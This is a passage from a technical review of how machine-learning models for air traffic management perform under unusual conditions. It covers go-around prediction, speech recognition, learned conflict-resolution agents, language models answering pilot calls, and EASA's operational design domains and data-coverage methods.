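More records of the same kind would fix a shortage of examples and, together with reweighting, correct much of the error caused by averaging. For example, the forecast for the An-124 would improve with every landing. Some events are too rare for this approach. At the rate of 0.08 a year calculated earlier for nationwide ground stops, collecting 30 examples would take 375 years. For such events, developers have to use data from other airports, other countries or simulators, and accept that it differs from local data.

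Under distribution shift, more training data help only if they come from the new conditions. Adding another million clear-day flights, for example, would not improve a forecast for a storm.

An experiment in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) shows why engineers should identify the cause of a rise in errors before choosing a remedy. The model estimated an aircraft's position and heading relative to a runway from images in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its mean squared error rose from 0.17 in the original conditions to 0.885 when the sensor degraded and 0.771 when the aircraft moved to a different runway. The remedy for the new runway was to retrain the model with extra weight on recent images, and the remedy for the degraded sensor was to replace it. Errors fell most when the remedy matched the cause. This was a simulated camera task, not an air traffic services task,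 but a control centre would face the same choice after a sudden rise in errors.

When a situation also causes a model's inputs to fail, the system needs independent sensors and communication lines, which more data cannot replace. More data also would not supply a deciding fact that no system records. In a chain of models, more data can improve each stage, but engineers still have to test the stages together with realistic errors.

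A larger archive can even mislead when it reflects past interventions, because the added records also include conflicts that controllers had already resolved. The model's estimate becomes more precise, but it still describes how traffic behaves when controllers are managing it. A tool that advises controllers on whether to act needs to predict what would happen if they did nothing.

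## Measured performance by application

To measure how much accuracy a model loses in unusual conditions, researchers need its error for ordinary cases and its error for unusual ones. Often they publish only a single average over both. If the mean absolute error over the whole test set is E and unusual cases make up a share p of the set, the mean absolute error for those cases can be as high as E/p, a limit that rises as they become rarer. Suppose an arrival-time model has a mean absolute error of 60 seconds, and 2% of the test flights had to hold, which means circling until there was room to land. The mean absolute error for those flights could be as high as 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

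The type of data also affects how well a result applies to a control room. The trajectory, delay and go-around results below come from operational records. The speech results come mostly from real radio calls, some of which researchers deliberately degraded. The results for conflict-resolution agents all come from simulation. None of the figures covers declared emergencies, so they are at best proxies for performance in those situations.

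### Trajectories, arrival times and delays

The collapse of air travel in 2020 caused a very large distribution shift in real traffic. *Aeolus* (2025), which presents a dataset of flight delays, includes an experiment on this shift. The researchers trained several kinds of model on two periods, March to August 2020 and only July and August, when traffic had partly recovered. They tested all the models on September and October 2020.

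The models were evaluated on accuracy and AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen delayed flight a higher score than a randomly chosen punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For arrivals, a model built from many decision trees and trained on the longer period had an AUC of 0.606 and an accuracy of about 61%. Across the models, leaving out the most abnormal months raised AUC by 0.023 and accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average.

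The models did slightly better when trained on July and August alone than on those two months plus four others. *Aeolus* attributes this to a fundamental change in how delays arose, but July and August were also the months closest to the test period, and recent data often help in normal years too. Repeating the experiment with the same months of 2019 would show how much of the gain was due to the pandemic.

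All the training data in this experiment date from the pandemic, so it does not show how a model built before 2020 would have performed when traffic collapsed. Project Bluebird could test this by applying its predictor, trained on 2019 flights, to its 2020 records. The predictor might perform reasonably well, because light traffic meant fewer queues and let controllers offer more direct routes, which makes flights easier to predict in some respects. But a delay model trained on busy years would tend to forecast congestion that no longer existed. Most individual flights in 2020 were nominal, so pandemic traffic can test how a model responds to a shift in conditions but provides little evidence about its performance in emergencies.

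Storms change the routes themselves. Lancia, Falanga and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction through an Inverse Approach*, forecast how flights will deviate around thunderstorms, using traffic records, wind data and maps of convective weather. Their model is a Gaussian mixture in three dimensions. The general form of such a model is

p(x) = Σ π_k · N(x; μ_k, S_k)

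Each k is a group of similar positions or paths, with probability π_k, centre μ_k and spread S_k. A mixture can therefore keep the paths on either side of a storm separate instead of averaging them.

Lancia and colleagues describe the performance as "robust" for reroutes up to 60 minutes ahead. A traffic manager would also need to know the model's error on storm days and on clear days, and how often it forecasts a reroute that does not happen. Forecasting 60 minutes ahead is difficult. A single thunderstorm cell often lasts less than an hour, although lines of storms last much longer, so the forecast may concern a storm that has not formed yet.

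Some researchers report results by aircraft type, which at least shows how a model performs on types with few records. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) does this for climbs and descents. It compares three methods that adapt during the flight with a baseline trajectory calculated once, at the start, from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. One method restarts the BADA calculation from the latest observed altitude. The other two also revise their estimate of how the particular aircraft is performing.

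All three adaptive methods had much smaller errors than the baseline, and the two that learned about the aircraft's performance also had a narrower range of errors than the BADA-based methods. This is encouraging for rare aircraft types, because a model needs fewer past flights of a type if it can learn from the first minutes of a climb that an aircraft is unusually heavy. However, adaptation relies on the next few minutes resembling the last few. After an engine failure, the earlier observations would distort the model's predictions until enough new ones had arrived. A breakdown by type also doesn't separate unusual situations from routine ones, since a Boeing 737 avoiding a storm is counted with all the other 737s.

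These studies concern delays, reroutes, and climbs and descents en route, so they do not show how much arrival-time predictions worsen during holding or after a change of runway. To measure this for holding, researchers need to separate predictions made before the decision to hold from those made after it. A sample of predictions from 30 minutes before landing, taken from all flights that held, would contain both. No model could have included the decision before it was made, but a model should have adjusted afterwards, so mixing the two groups would confuse a lack of information with a poor model. For a runway change, the dividing point is the time of the announcement.

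### Go-around prediction in SafeOPS

SafeOPS aimed to predict a rare event, the go-around, and warn tower controllers when an arriving aircraft was likely to abandon its landing. The project was part of SESAR, the European Union's research programme for modernising air traffic management, and closed in January 2023. The warning matters most when a runway handles both arrivals and departures. If an aircraft takes off just before the next arrival goes around, both climb away close together, and the one behind may fly into the other's wake.

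*SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 646 days of position and weather reports from two major European airports. The first airport had 1,237 go-arounds in 377,712 approaches, and the second had 646 in 227,044, or about three per thousand at each. For every approach, the team calculated more than 200 inputs, including the aircraft's speed, height and distance from the runway centreline, the wind, the gap to the aircraft ahead, and the number of go-arounds at the airport in the previous 10, 30 and 60 minutes.

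Because a program that always predicted a landing would be right 99.67% of the time at the first airport, the team used precision and recall instead of overall accuracy:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = correct alerts / all go-arounds

Precision falls when the model raises false alarms, and recall falls when it misses go-arounds. Both were calculated at four distances from the runway threshold.

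| Distance | First airport: precision | First airport: recall | Second airport: precision | Second airport: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nautical miles | 90% (37 of 41) | 15% | 70% (7 of 10) | 5% |
| 6 nautical miles | 78% (51 of 65) | 21% | 91% (10 of 11) | 8% |
| 4 nautical miles | 91% (62 of 68) | 25% | 87% (27 of 31) | 21% |
| 2 nautical miles | 88% (100 of 113) | 40% | 88% (44 of 50) | 34% |

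The counts in brackets are reconstructed from the published percentages. All 16 percentages match whole-number counts if the test sets contained 247 and 129 go-arounds, a fifth of each airport's total. If these counts are right, some of the precision figures are very uncertain. For example, the 91% precision at six miles from the second airport is based on 11 alerts, and its 95% confidence interval is about 59% to nearly 100%.

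At four miles from the first airport, the model caught 62 go-arounds, missed 185 and raised six false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 99.75%, hardly better than always predicting a landing. But an aircraft with an alert had a 91% chance of going around, compared with 0.33% for an average arrival. Having no alert lowered the chance only from 0.33% to 0.25%, and Beller and colleagues warn that controllers must not treat the absence of an alert as a prediction that the aircraft will land.

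The published share of landings at the first airport that the six-mile model classified correctly is 0.9989, which does not fit the other published values. That share would mean about 80 false alarms, but the precision of 78% implies 14, or a share of 0.9998. The published value probably has two digits swapped.

Recall rises as the aircraft gets closer to the runway, probably because an unstable approach becomes easier to detect. The model more likely missed many go-arounds because their causes appeared after the prediction or were missing from the inputs, such as an aircraft ahead that was slow to leave the runway. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason, since the two airports supplied 1,883 go-arounds between them. The published figures do not separate go-arounds by cause, so they do not show whether the model predicted isolated events or mainly clusters on days of bad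 weather, which the counts of recent go-arounds would help it recognise.

Controllers also need the alert early enough to use it. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft is about 1 minute 40 seconds from the runway at four miles and about 50 seconds at two miles. In a simple simulation with one arriving and one departing aircraft, shown on a television that imitated a radar screen, correct alerts at four and six miles reduced the controllers' workload. The alert at two miles did not change what happened because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off.

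False alerts could lead a controller to leave a departure slot empty or to order a go-around for an aircraft that would have landed. The team estimated that about 3 in 10,000 approaches would cause some loss of capacity, and weighed this against seven go-arounds with a safety benefit. These benefits are much less certain than the precision and recall, which come from operational data.

Measuring the precision in service would have the same problem as learning from conflicts that controllers have already resolved. If a controller who trusts the alert tells the arrival to go around, the records will show the alert as correct even if the aircraft would otherwise have landed. A model retrained on those records would learn from outcomes that its own alerts had influenced.

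After the simulations, the team planned to simulate a larger set of scenarios and carry out a cost-benefit analysis, from which it hoped to derive a minimum acceptable precision. SafeOPS ended at an early research stage, well short of a trial in a working tower.

### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted and N the number of words actually spoken. All words count equally, which is a poor match for air traffic control. Consider "Lufthansa one two four good morning descend flight level one two zero", which has 12 words. Leaving out "good morning" gives an error rate of 17% and does no harm. Getting one digit of the flight level wrong gives only 8%, but could send the aircraft into another's path. *ATCCaps*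 (2026), which presents a speech dataset built around callsigns, makes the same point: a transcript has to preserve the items that determine what an instruction means.

Speech recognisers make far fewer errors on clean speech than on real radio. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator with automated pilots, reports results for WhisperATC, a version of OpenAI's Whisper adapted to air traffic control. Its word error rate was 1.19% on ATCOSIM, which contains clean recordings from control-room simulations, and 16.74% on ATCO2, which contains real radio calls. Before adaptation, Whisper's rates on the same datasets were 16.74% and 24.03%. These figures are second-hand, and 16.74% appears twice, so one instance may be a copying error. The datasets also differ in speakers and accents, so noise does not account for the whole gap. Even so, a developer who tested only on simulator speech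 would greatly underestimate the errors on a live frequency.

Error rates on real radio calls also vary widely around the average. The best recogniser from the ATCO2 project had a mean word error rate of 26.8% on live recordings, but *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (Blatt and Klakow, 2024) reports that 24% of the transcripts had an error rate of 40% or more, and 9% were above 60%. The project had also discarded roughly a tenth of its recordings because the noise was louder than the speech, so the recogniser's performance on those is unknown.

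Blatt and Klakow then tested how well software could identify the callsign from damaged transcripts. They first trained the software on a larger set, then used about 1,100 transcripts from Prague airport, roughly 900 of them for further training. For each call, the software had to choose among about 30 aircraft within about 100 kilometres of the airport. The transcripts were real, but the researchers damaged them by inserting recognition errors, removing words from the beginning, or deleting the whole transcript.

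Removing the beginning of a call imitates a speaker who starts talking before the transmitter is on. This especially harms callsign recognition because callsigns usually come first or last. Without their first three words, "Lufthansa one two four lima echo" and "Ryanair three five four lima echo" are identical. With four words removed, a model that matched the text against the list of callsigns identified fewer than half of them correctly.

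Training on damaged transcripts reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 30% when the test transcripts had many errors, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean transcripts. Adding aircraft positions to the text-matching model added up to another 15% to its accuracy at high error rates. Controllers tend to give certain instructions in certain places, such as descents along the arrival routes, so the combined model favours aircraft in places where the recognised instruction is common.

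The most extreme test was a missing transcript, which left only the positions and callsigns of the aircraft nearby.

| Word error rate of the training transcripts | Text matching only | Earlier, larger model | Text and positions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3% correct | 0% correct | 16% correct |
| 41% | 7% correct | 12% correct | 33% correct |
| 64% | 6% correct | 31% correct | 37% correct |

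A random guess would be right about 3% of the time, so 37% is impressive for a call that the software could not read. The software is still wrong nearly two times out of three, and a message that the callsign is unknown would serve a controller better. The test set held only about 100 transcripts, so the 37% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

These remedies are likely to work better for noise than for emergencies. The combined model learns from ordinary traffic which instructions are common in each location. An aircraft in distress may be far from any normal route, and the controller may give it an instruction never given there before. The position data would then make the wrong aircraft seem more likely. The artificial damage also does not change the wording of a call, whereas a distress call may contain words that are nearly absent from the training data, spoken fast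 and with an alarm sounding in the cockpit.

The closest evidence on unfamiliar airports and informal phrasing comes from an airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions and intentions to each other on a shared frequency. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports a test of two general-purpose models on real calls from this airport. One model transcribed the speech, and the other inferred which aircraft was speaking and what its pilot intended. The researchers ran the test with and without information about this setting in the models' prompts.

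| Measure | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 60.55% | 33.97% |
| Speaker correctly identified | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| Intention correctly labelled | 32.8% | 82.8% |

The models improved greatly without any retraining. This would help a service that wants to use one recogniser at many airports, provided someone keeps the local information up to date. The word error rate can hide a problem, but it can also make one look worse than it is; for example, the system identified 95% of speakers even though it got a third of the words wrong. However, it still got about one intention in six wrong, and an air traffic control unit would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

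Distress calls are so rare that a dataset of about a thousand transcripts, such as the one from Prague, would probably contain none. Researchers could collect them from incident archives or ask pilots to act them out in a simulator. Acted calls would have the right vocabulary, but the pilots might not sound the way they would in a real emergency.

### Conflict resolution by learned agents

In early work on learned agents, researchers often trained and tested an agent in the same small piece of airspace. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) describes a harder test. The researchers trained an agent on the simplest of four simulated sectors and then used it, without retraining, in the other three. They also varied the traffic, with a new aircraft entering every 2.6 to 3 minutes in dense traffic and every 6 to 10 minutes in light traffic.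 They scored the agent by the number of aircraft that left the sector without a conflict. They mainly wanted to evaluate an added safety module, but the design suits measuring performance on unfamiliar geometry.

Later researchers tried to prevent the loss of performance by varying the training. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) trained on many automatically generated sectors with different crossing angles and traffic densities. They also described each nearby aircraft by its distance and direction from the agent's own aircraft, so that the agent did not depend on the map of a particular sector. Their best model had a near-zero rate of near mid-air collisions, both in airspace with fixed routes and in airspace without them.

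This is one of the clearer cases of performance holding up, but the simulated traffic differs from today's airline traffic. The aircraft are air taxis that can slow to a hover, and the agent controls only their speed. The study defines a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet, whereas the default separation minimum is 5 nautical miles, about 60 times as far. Aziz and Wei report that their best model shortened breaches of that minimum, which implies that some still occurred. In air traffic control, each would be a reportable incident. The study also assumes that every reported position is accurate.

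Policies can also be trained in dense traffic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, used a policy that can keep several solutions open, such as a turn or a climb, whereas earlier policies tended to settle on one. The policy chooses among 27 combinations of heading, speed and level changes. In their densest simulated traffic, its success rate was 94.1%, and near mid-air collisions were about 59% less frequent than with the next-best method.

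Training started with sparse traffic and progressed to dense traffic, so the 94.1% success rate applies to conditions that were difficult but familiar. The 5.9% failure rate, about one in 17, is high for a safety task. If one type of encounter made up 5% of the tests, the agent could have failed every one of them and still had this success rate. Each agent also observes only the three nearest aircraft, so a fourth that is further away but approaching fast would not influence its decision.

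A test set that comes from the same generator as the training set cannot show whether performance drops in unusual conditions. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial Project Bluebird sector with one or two aircraft, all Boeing 757-300s. Only details such as routes, starting positions and levels varied at random. The researchers aimed to combine a burst of small instructions into one realistic instruction, and an agent with five basic actions followed routes about as well as one with 37. The results do not show how the agent would perform with a third aircraft, another aircraft type or a failure, which the researchers did not set out to test.

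One study set a stricter safety goal than most earlier studies, in which its agent was meant to keep two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart even if it issued no further instructions. Many researchers penalise an agent only when separation is lost, which allows it to leave two aircraft on a collision course and turn one at the last moment. Both kinds of agent might score the same in normal simulated traffic, but if the radio then failed, only the agent with the stricter goal would have left the aircraft safe.

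*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, a rules-based agent designed to simulate the next hour with varying winds and slow pilot responses, as well as the loss of radio contact described earlier. The evidence so far consists of walkthroughs with British controllers and initial tests on simplified scenarios, so there is no failure rate to compare with those of learned agents.

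Surveillance errors have received more attention in research on small drones, which depend on satellite positions and have no radar to check them. The learned policy in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) had almost no near mid-air collisions in simulation when positions were accurate. The policy was trained only with accurate positions, and this result does not hold when positions are false.

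Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, included false positions in the training. Their simulated drones fly along two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross and later merge. Once a second, each drone observes the traffic and decides whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. With probability R, a simulated adversary replaces the true traffic picture S with a false one:

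S_false = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

V is the policy's estimate of the total future reward from a given picture, and its gradient ∇V is how V changes with each number in the picture. The adversary shifts each number by the maximum allowed amount κ, in the direction that lowers V. This formula approximates the worst case well when κ is small, and is much quicker to calculate than a search through all possible false pictures.

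When up to 35% of the observations were false, the policy trained with an adversary kept collisions near zero and did better than one trained without it. The researchers also proved that, with a suitable term in the training objective, the performance loss grows at most in proportion to R. Few other studies of learned separation show that performance is maintained when surveillance is faulty.

The result depends on how the errors behave. The researchers matched κ to typical position errors in cities, where reflections from buildings displace positions by 10 to 60 metres, but spoofing can displace them by miles. In their model, the picture also has an independent chance of being false each second. At R = 35%, five false pictures in a row would occur only about 0.5% of the time, whereas real jamming can last for hours. The picture with the lowest V will usually show the traffic as more dangerous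 than it is. A false picture that shows two converging drones as well apart may be more dangerous, but the formula does not select it.

Tests of language models have so far mainly measured whether they can talk like a controller. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed 36 radio exchanges between controllers and the pilot of a Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They then had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the pilot's calls in order, and compared the answers with the real controllers' replies. Varying the prompts and repeating the runs produced 540 conversations.

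In half the conversations, each model saw its own earlier replies. In the other half, the researchers replaced those replies with the real controllers' words before the next call. The difference shows how much a model's own mistakes worsen its later replies. With the most detailed prompt, performance fell sharply as errors accumulated, and supplying the correct history restored it. In one example, a model that had been merely acknowledging calls replied "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward tower. Given the correct history, it named the right tower and frequency.

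A worked example from another flight improved the answers, but adding more rules to the prompt generally did not. The models reliably imitated the form of controllers' speech but were weaker on its operational content. The evaluation used a single routine flight, so the average similarity scores do not show how the models would handle an emergency. The simulated pilot's calls were also fixed in advance, so the pilot never followed a wrong instruction and the study could not measure the consequences of one.

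One benchmark that Ghazanfari and colleagues cite tested whether models that process both text and images could sort situations into nominal and dangerous. The models judged traffic around airports without towers, using radio transcripts, weather reports, aircraft tracks and charts. They scored above 0.85 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the two classes equally, so a model cannot score well by calling everything nominal. The benchmark tested only whether models recognise danger, and a model that can do that may still give the wrong instruction.

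## Defining the conditions in which a model may be used

The SafeOPS results for go-around prediction come from two airports, and nobody knows how well the model would perform at a third. Before a service uses a model, the model's developers therefore have to state the conditions to which the test results apply, and the service has to decide what to do in all other conditions. Aviation engineers write two descriptions of the conditions of use, one for the whole system and one for its learned component.

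### From the operational domain to the ODD

The operational domain covers all the conditions in which the whole system has to work, while the operational design domain (ODD) covers those for which developers have designed the machine-learning component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses both terms in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024).

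The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry, where engineers describe it through driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues propose describing it through data instead in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). Under this approach, developers name the parameters, give the permitted range of each and, where it matters, state how often each value occurs.

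Taken together, the two documents describe roughly this procedure:

1. Developers write a concept of operations, which explains who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios. EASA wants these to include scenarios in which the system is not performing as it should.
2. From the scenarios, they work out the operational domain.
3. They divide the system's function among its parts and decide which parts will contain a learned model. Each part receives its share of the operational domain.
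4. They narrow the model's share to the conditions in which it performs well enough, and add parameters that matter only to the model, such as the age of a wind measurement.
5. They trace each ODD parameter back to the operational domain where they can, ask experts to review the list, and revise it as training reveals weak spots.

Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component that works only during take-off. It receives speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. Too few recorded take-offs took place below sea level to train a model, so the model's altitude range starts at 0 feet. Take-offs below sea level remain in the component's domain, so something other than the model has to handle them.

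The ODD is usually smaller than the operational domain, but EASA allows exceptions for individual parameters. For example, if a tool will be used in headwinds of up to 40 knots, developers might train its model on headwinds of up to 50 knots, so that 40 is not at the edge of the training data.

### An ODD for an arrival-spacing tool

The table gives a short ODD for a tool that shows approach controllers how far apart to place two arrivals. The airport and the numbers are invented.

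| Parameter | Operational domain of the spacing service | ODD of the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Any wind in which aircraft can land | Headwind of 0 to 40 knots; crosswind up to 25 knots, or up to 15 if visibility is below 3,000 metres |
| Aircraft types | All types that the airport accepts | The 40 types with at least 500 recorded landings each |
| Runways | 27L, 27R, 09L and 09R | 27L and 27R, when open for landing |
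| Visibility | Any visibility in which aircraft can land | At least 1,500 metres |
| Data sources | Radar, or pilots' position reports if radar fails | Radar positions at most 5 seconds old; wind measurements at most 10 minutes old |

The crosswind limit depends on the visibility because this airport has few records of landings with both a strong crosswind and poor visibility. EASA expects developers to state such dependencies, since separate ranges for each condition would include combinations that are rare in the data.

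Suppose debris closes runway 27L at 14:02. Arrivals for that runway are then outside the ODD but still in the operational domain, because controllers have to send the aircraft somewhere. The case is clear as long as somebody enters the closure at once. If the runway's status isn't updated in the system until 14:05, the tool will keep placing markers for the closed runway for three minutes.

Controllers then move the arrivals to 27R, and every value in the table is within its range again. But 27R now has twice its usual traffic, and some aircraft are turning towards it late from the other approach. The records may include very few hours like this. The table has no parameter for these conditions, so the ODD includes a situation in which the model's accuracy is unknown.

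A larger gap is that the table does not account for engine failure. A twin-engined aircraft that loses an engine ten miles from the runway may fly the approach at an unusual speed, yet it can still satisfy every line of the table if its type is listed, the wind is moderate, the runway is open and the radar data are fresh. The failure belongs in the operational domain because the definition of foreseeable conditions that EASA uses covers "normal, non-normal, and emergency conditions".

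Kaakai and colleagues sort parameters into three groups: environmental, operational and system health. Health parameters define whether a component must work only when nothing has failed or also after specified failures. The table covers the health of the data sources but not of the aircraft. The developers could add a line such as "no declared emergency or reported fault on either aircraft". The engine failure would then be outside the ODD only once the crew reported it.

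### Edge cases, corner cases and novel inputs

An edge case is an input with one parameter at the border of the ODD, such as an ordinary approach in a headwind of exactly 40 knots. In a corner case, two or more parameters are at the border at once. For example, the headwind is 40 knots, the crosswind is at its limit, visibility is 1,500 metres and the radar positions are 5 seconds old.

These definitions follow Kaakai and colleagues, who place both edge and corner cases on the ODD's boundary. EASA instead defines them by frequency, so that an edge case has a rare value for one parameter and a corner case has rare values for at least two. The choice of definition affects which cases developers test. At a windy coastal airport, a 40-knot headwind may be on the boundary but common. An aircraft type with only 500 landings is rare in the data, but it can't be on a boundary because a list of types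 doesn't have one. A test plan should include both boundary cases and rare cases.

Border cases can also make up most of the combinations in an ODD. If an ODD has six parameters, each divided into ten bands, only 8⁶ of the 10⁶ combinations, or 26%, have no parameter in its lowest or highest band. About 39% have exactly one parameter in an end band, and only 64 combinations have all six there.

Some corners cannot occur. In the take-off example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is an infeasible corner case because no runway is that high. However, developers need to be careful when ruling out corners. They might delete the combination of strong wind and very low visibility because dense fog hardly ever persists in a 40-knot wind, but a blizzard would produce both.

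Inputs can also be on the wrong side of the border. EASA and Kaakai and colleagues use the same three terms for the main possibilities:

- An outlier is outside the range of at least one parameter. An An-124 arriving at the airport above would be an outlier because its type is not listed.
- An inlier is inside the ODD because of a data error. If a headwind of 25 metres per second (49 knots) enters the system as 25 knots, the tool will accept it.
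- A novelty is inside the ODD as written, but would be outside if the developers had included another parameter. The engine failure is a novelty until someone adds a line about the health of the aircraft.

Checking ranges will find the An-124 but not the wrong unit or the failed engine. An independent wind measurement could expose the wrong unit.

### Completeness, representativeness and the size of the task

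EASA asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) in enough detail, and representative if their values occur about as often as they do in real use.

Completeness is hard to achieve even with a few parameters. If developers describe arrivals by headwind, crosswind, visibility, the types of the two aircraft and the age of the wind measurement, and divide each parameter into ten bands or groups, they get a million combinations. 200,000 landings can fill at most a fifth of these. If every combination were equally likely, the landings would fill about 18% on average, because some would have the same combination. Filling every combination would take about 14 million landings on average, or 72 years at 200,000 a year. Real traffic is very uneven, so it would fill fewer combinations and take longer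 to fill them all.

For a single combination with probability p per landing, the chance that n landings contain no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a combination of conditions occurs with probability p per landing, developers need data from about 3/p landings to have a 95% chance of at least one example. For a combination that occurs once in a million landings, they would need about three million. One example would still be too few to estimate the model's error under those conditions.

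A weaker target is to cover all pairs of values. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of bands, so there are only 1,500 combinations to cover, and each landing covers 15 of them. But a model may handle strong crosswinds with old wind data, and strong crosswinds with a light aircraft behind a heavy one, yet fail when all three conditions occur together.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. Filling the empty combinations would take at least 800,000 simulated landings, four for every real one, and the data would no longer resemble the airport's traffic. If developers keep the real proportions instead, most combinations stay empty. Developers could address this by keeping two test sets, one with the real proportions to estimate the average error and another with many unusual cases to look for failures.

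### Methods for measuring coverage

EASA's concept paper draws on MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project on how to meet such objectives. The paper's account of completeness, which relies on the project's results, is cautious. Developers have to assess it case by case, with several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. EASA lists four techniques from MLEAP's interim report:

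- Principal component analysis reduces many parameters to the two or three directions in which the data vary most. Engineers then look for gaps and dense clusters in a plot.
- Graph-based analysis follows combinations of features through a branching diagram and shows which branches contain most of the data. It suits problems with few parameters.
- Entropy-based analysis measures how complex the samples are, in order to find regions that are probably too complex for the number of examples in them.
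- Sample-wise similarity compares two datasets, such as the training and test sets, example by example.

These techniques can reveal a lopsided dataset, but none proves that the data are complete. A clear gap in six dimensions may be hidden in a two-dimensional plot, because points from other parts of the ODD cover it. Real traffic is also uneven, so an evenly filled plot may be the wrong goal.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tried to measure completeness by counting. They divide each parameter into bands, list all the combinations, and remove those that are impossible or not critical. They then count how many of the remaining combinations have at least one example. Coverage is sufficient only when all of them do.

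They tried this on VerticalCAS, an airborne system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five parameters (the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the system's previous advice) form 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by leaving out the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. A ground tool for air traffic services would present the same counting problem.

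A further reduction came from physics. The system's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With τ seconds left, the height difference therefore matters only up to

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

With ten seconds left, that is 633 feet, so a pair 1,000 feet apart can be ignored. The team also removed pairs whose vertical distance was growing. This left 76,416 combinations.

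The dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62%, so a large number of rows evidently does not indicate high coverage. The low figure is not surprising, because Stefani and colleagues had not collected the data to demonstrate coverage. Before the physical limits were applied, the data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, but the limits excluded more than two-thirds of the covered ones as irrelevant. The most useful result is the list of missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

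Stefani and colleagues' claim that the physical limits preserve every safety-relevant combination is true only under their assumptions. By far the largest reduction in combinations came before the limits were applied, and part of it depended on the assumption that the other aircraft flies level. If that aircraft can also climb or descend, the distance between the two can shrink twice as fast, and many of the excluded combinations become relevant again. An aircraft that is moving away can also reverse its climb or descent.

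A spacing tool would have similar difficulties. Suppose the aircraft behind is never more than 40 knots faster than the one ahead, which flies the last 10 miles at 140 knots. The gap can then shrink by at most 2.9 miles. Pairs that start more than 6 miles apart would stay above a 3-mile minimum, so developers might exclude them all. But if a fault makes the aircraft ahead slow down far more than usual, the gap could shrink further and an excluded pair could fall below the minimum. Limits based on normal behaviour can therefore remove cases that a test of non-nominal situations should contain.

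The team acknowledges that even full coverage would be "necessary but not sufficient". A combination counts as covered if it has one example, whether or not the model handled it correctly.

The same group examined representativeness in a later paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They begin with the source of each parameter's expected distribution, preferring real-world data, then reference simulations, then an assumption with a physical basis, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. For emergencies, developers will often have to rely on sources low on this list.

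EASA mentions the chi-squared test as one way to compare data with an expected distribution, but the team found it unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose that landings should divide equally between two runways and the actual split is 50.5% to 49.5%. With 2,000 landings the test statistic is 0.2, which is unremarkable. With 200,000 it is 20, and the test rejects the data over a difference that hardly matters. The team therefore recommends two measures of the size of the difference, Cramér's V and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

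D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the share of cases that should fall into band x, and Q(x) is the share that does. A divergence of zero means a perfect match. Stefani and colleagues suggest calling a divergence below 0.05 excellent, one from 0.05 to 0.15 good, and one of 0.5 or more a failure. They stress that these are engineering guidelines, not regulatory limits. They give an empty band a share of one in a million to keep the divergence finite.

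This measure is a poor safeguard for rare conditions because it stays low even when the data omit them. If 0.1% of landings should occur in a certain wind, but the data contain none and are otherwise in proportion, the divergence is about 0.006, which counts as excellent. If the share should be 1%, the divergence is 0.08, which is still good. Developers therefore need to check rare bands one by one. The method also examines each parameter separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of common values.

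EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse a model may perform in use than in development, known as a generalisation bound. One well-known version is

gap < √( ( d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ) ) / n )

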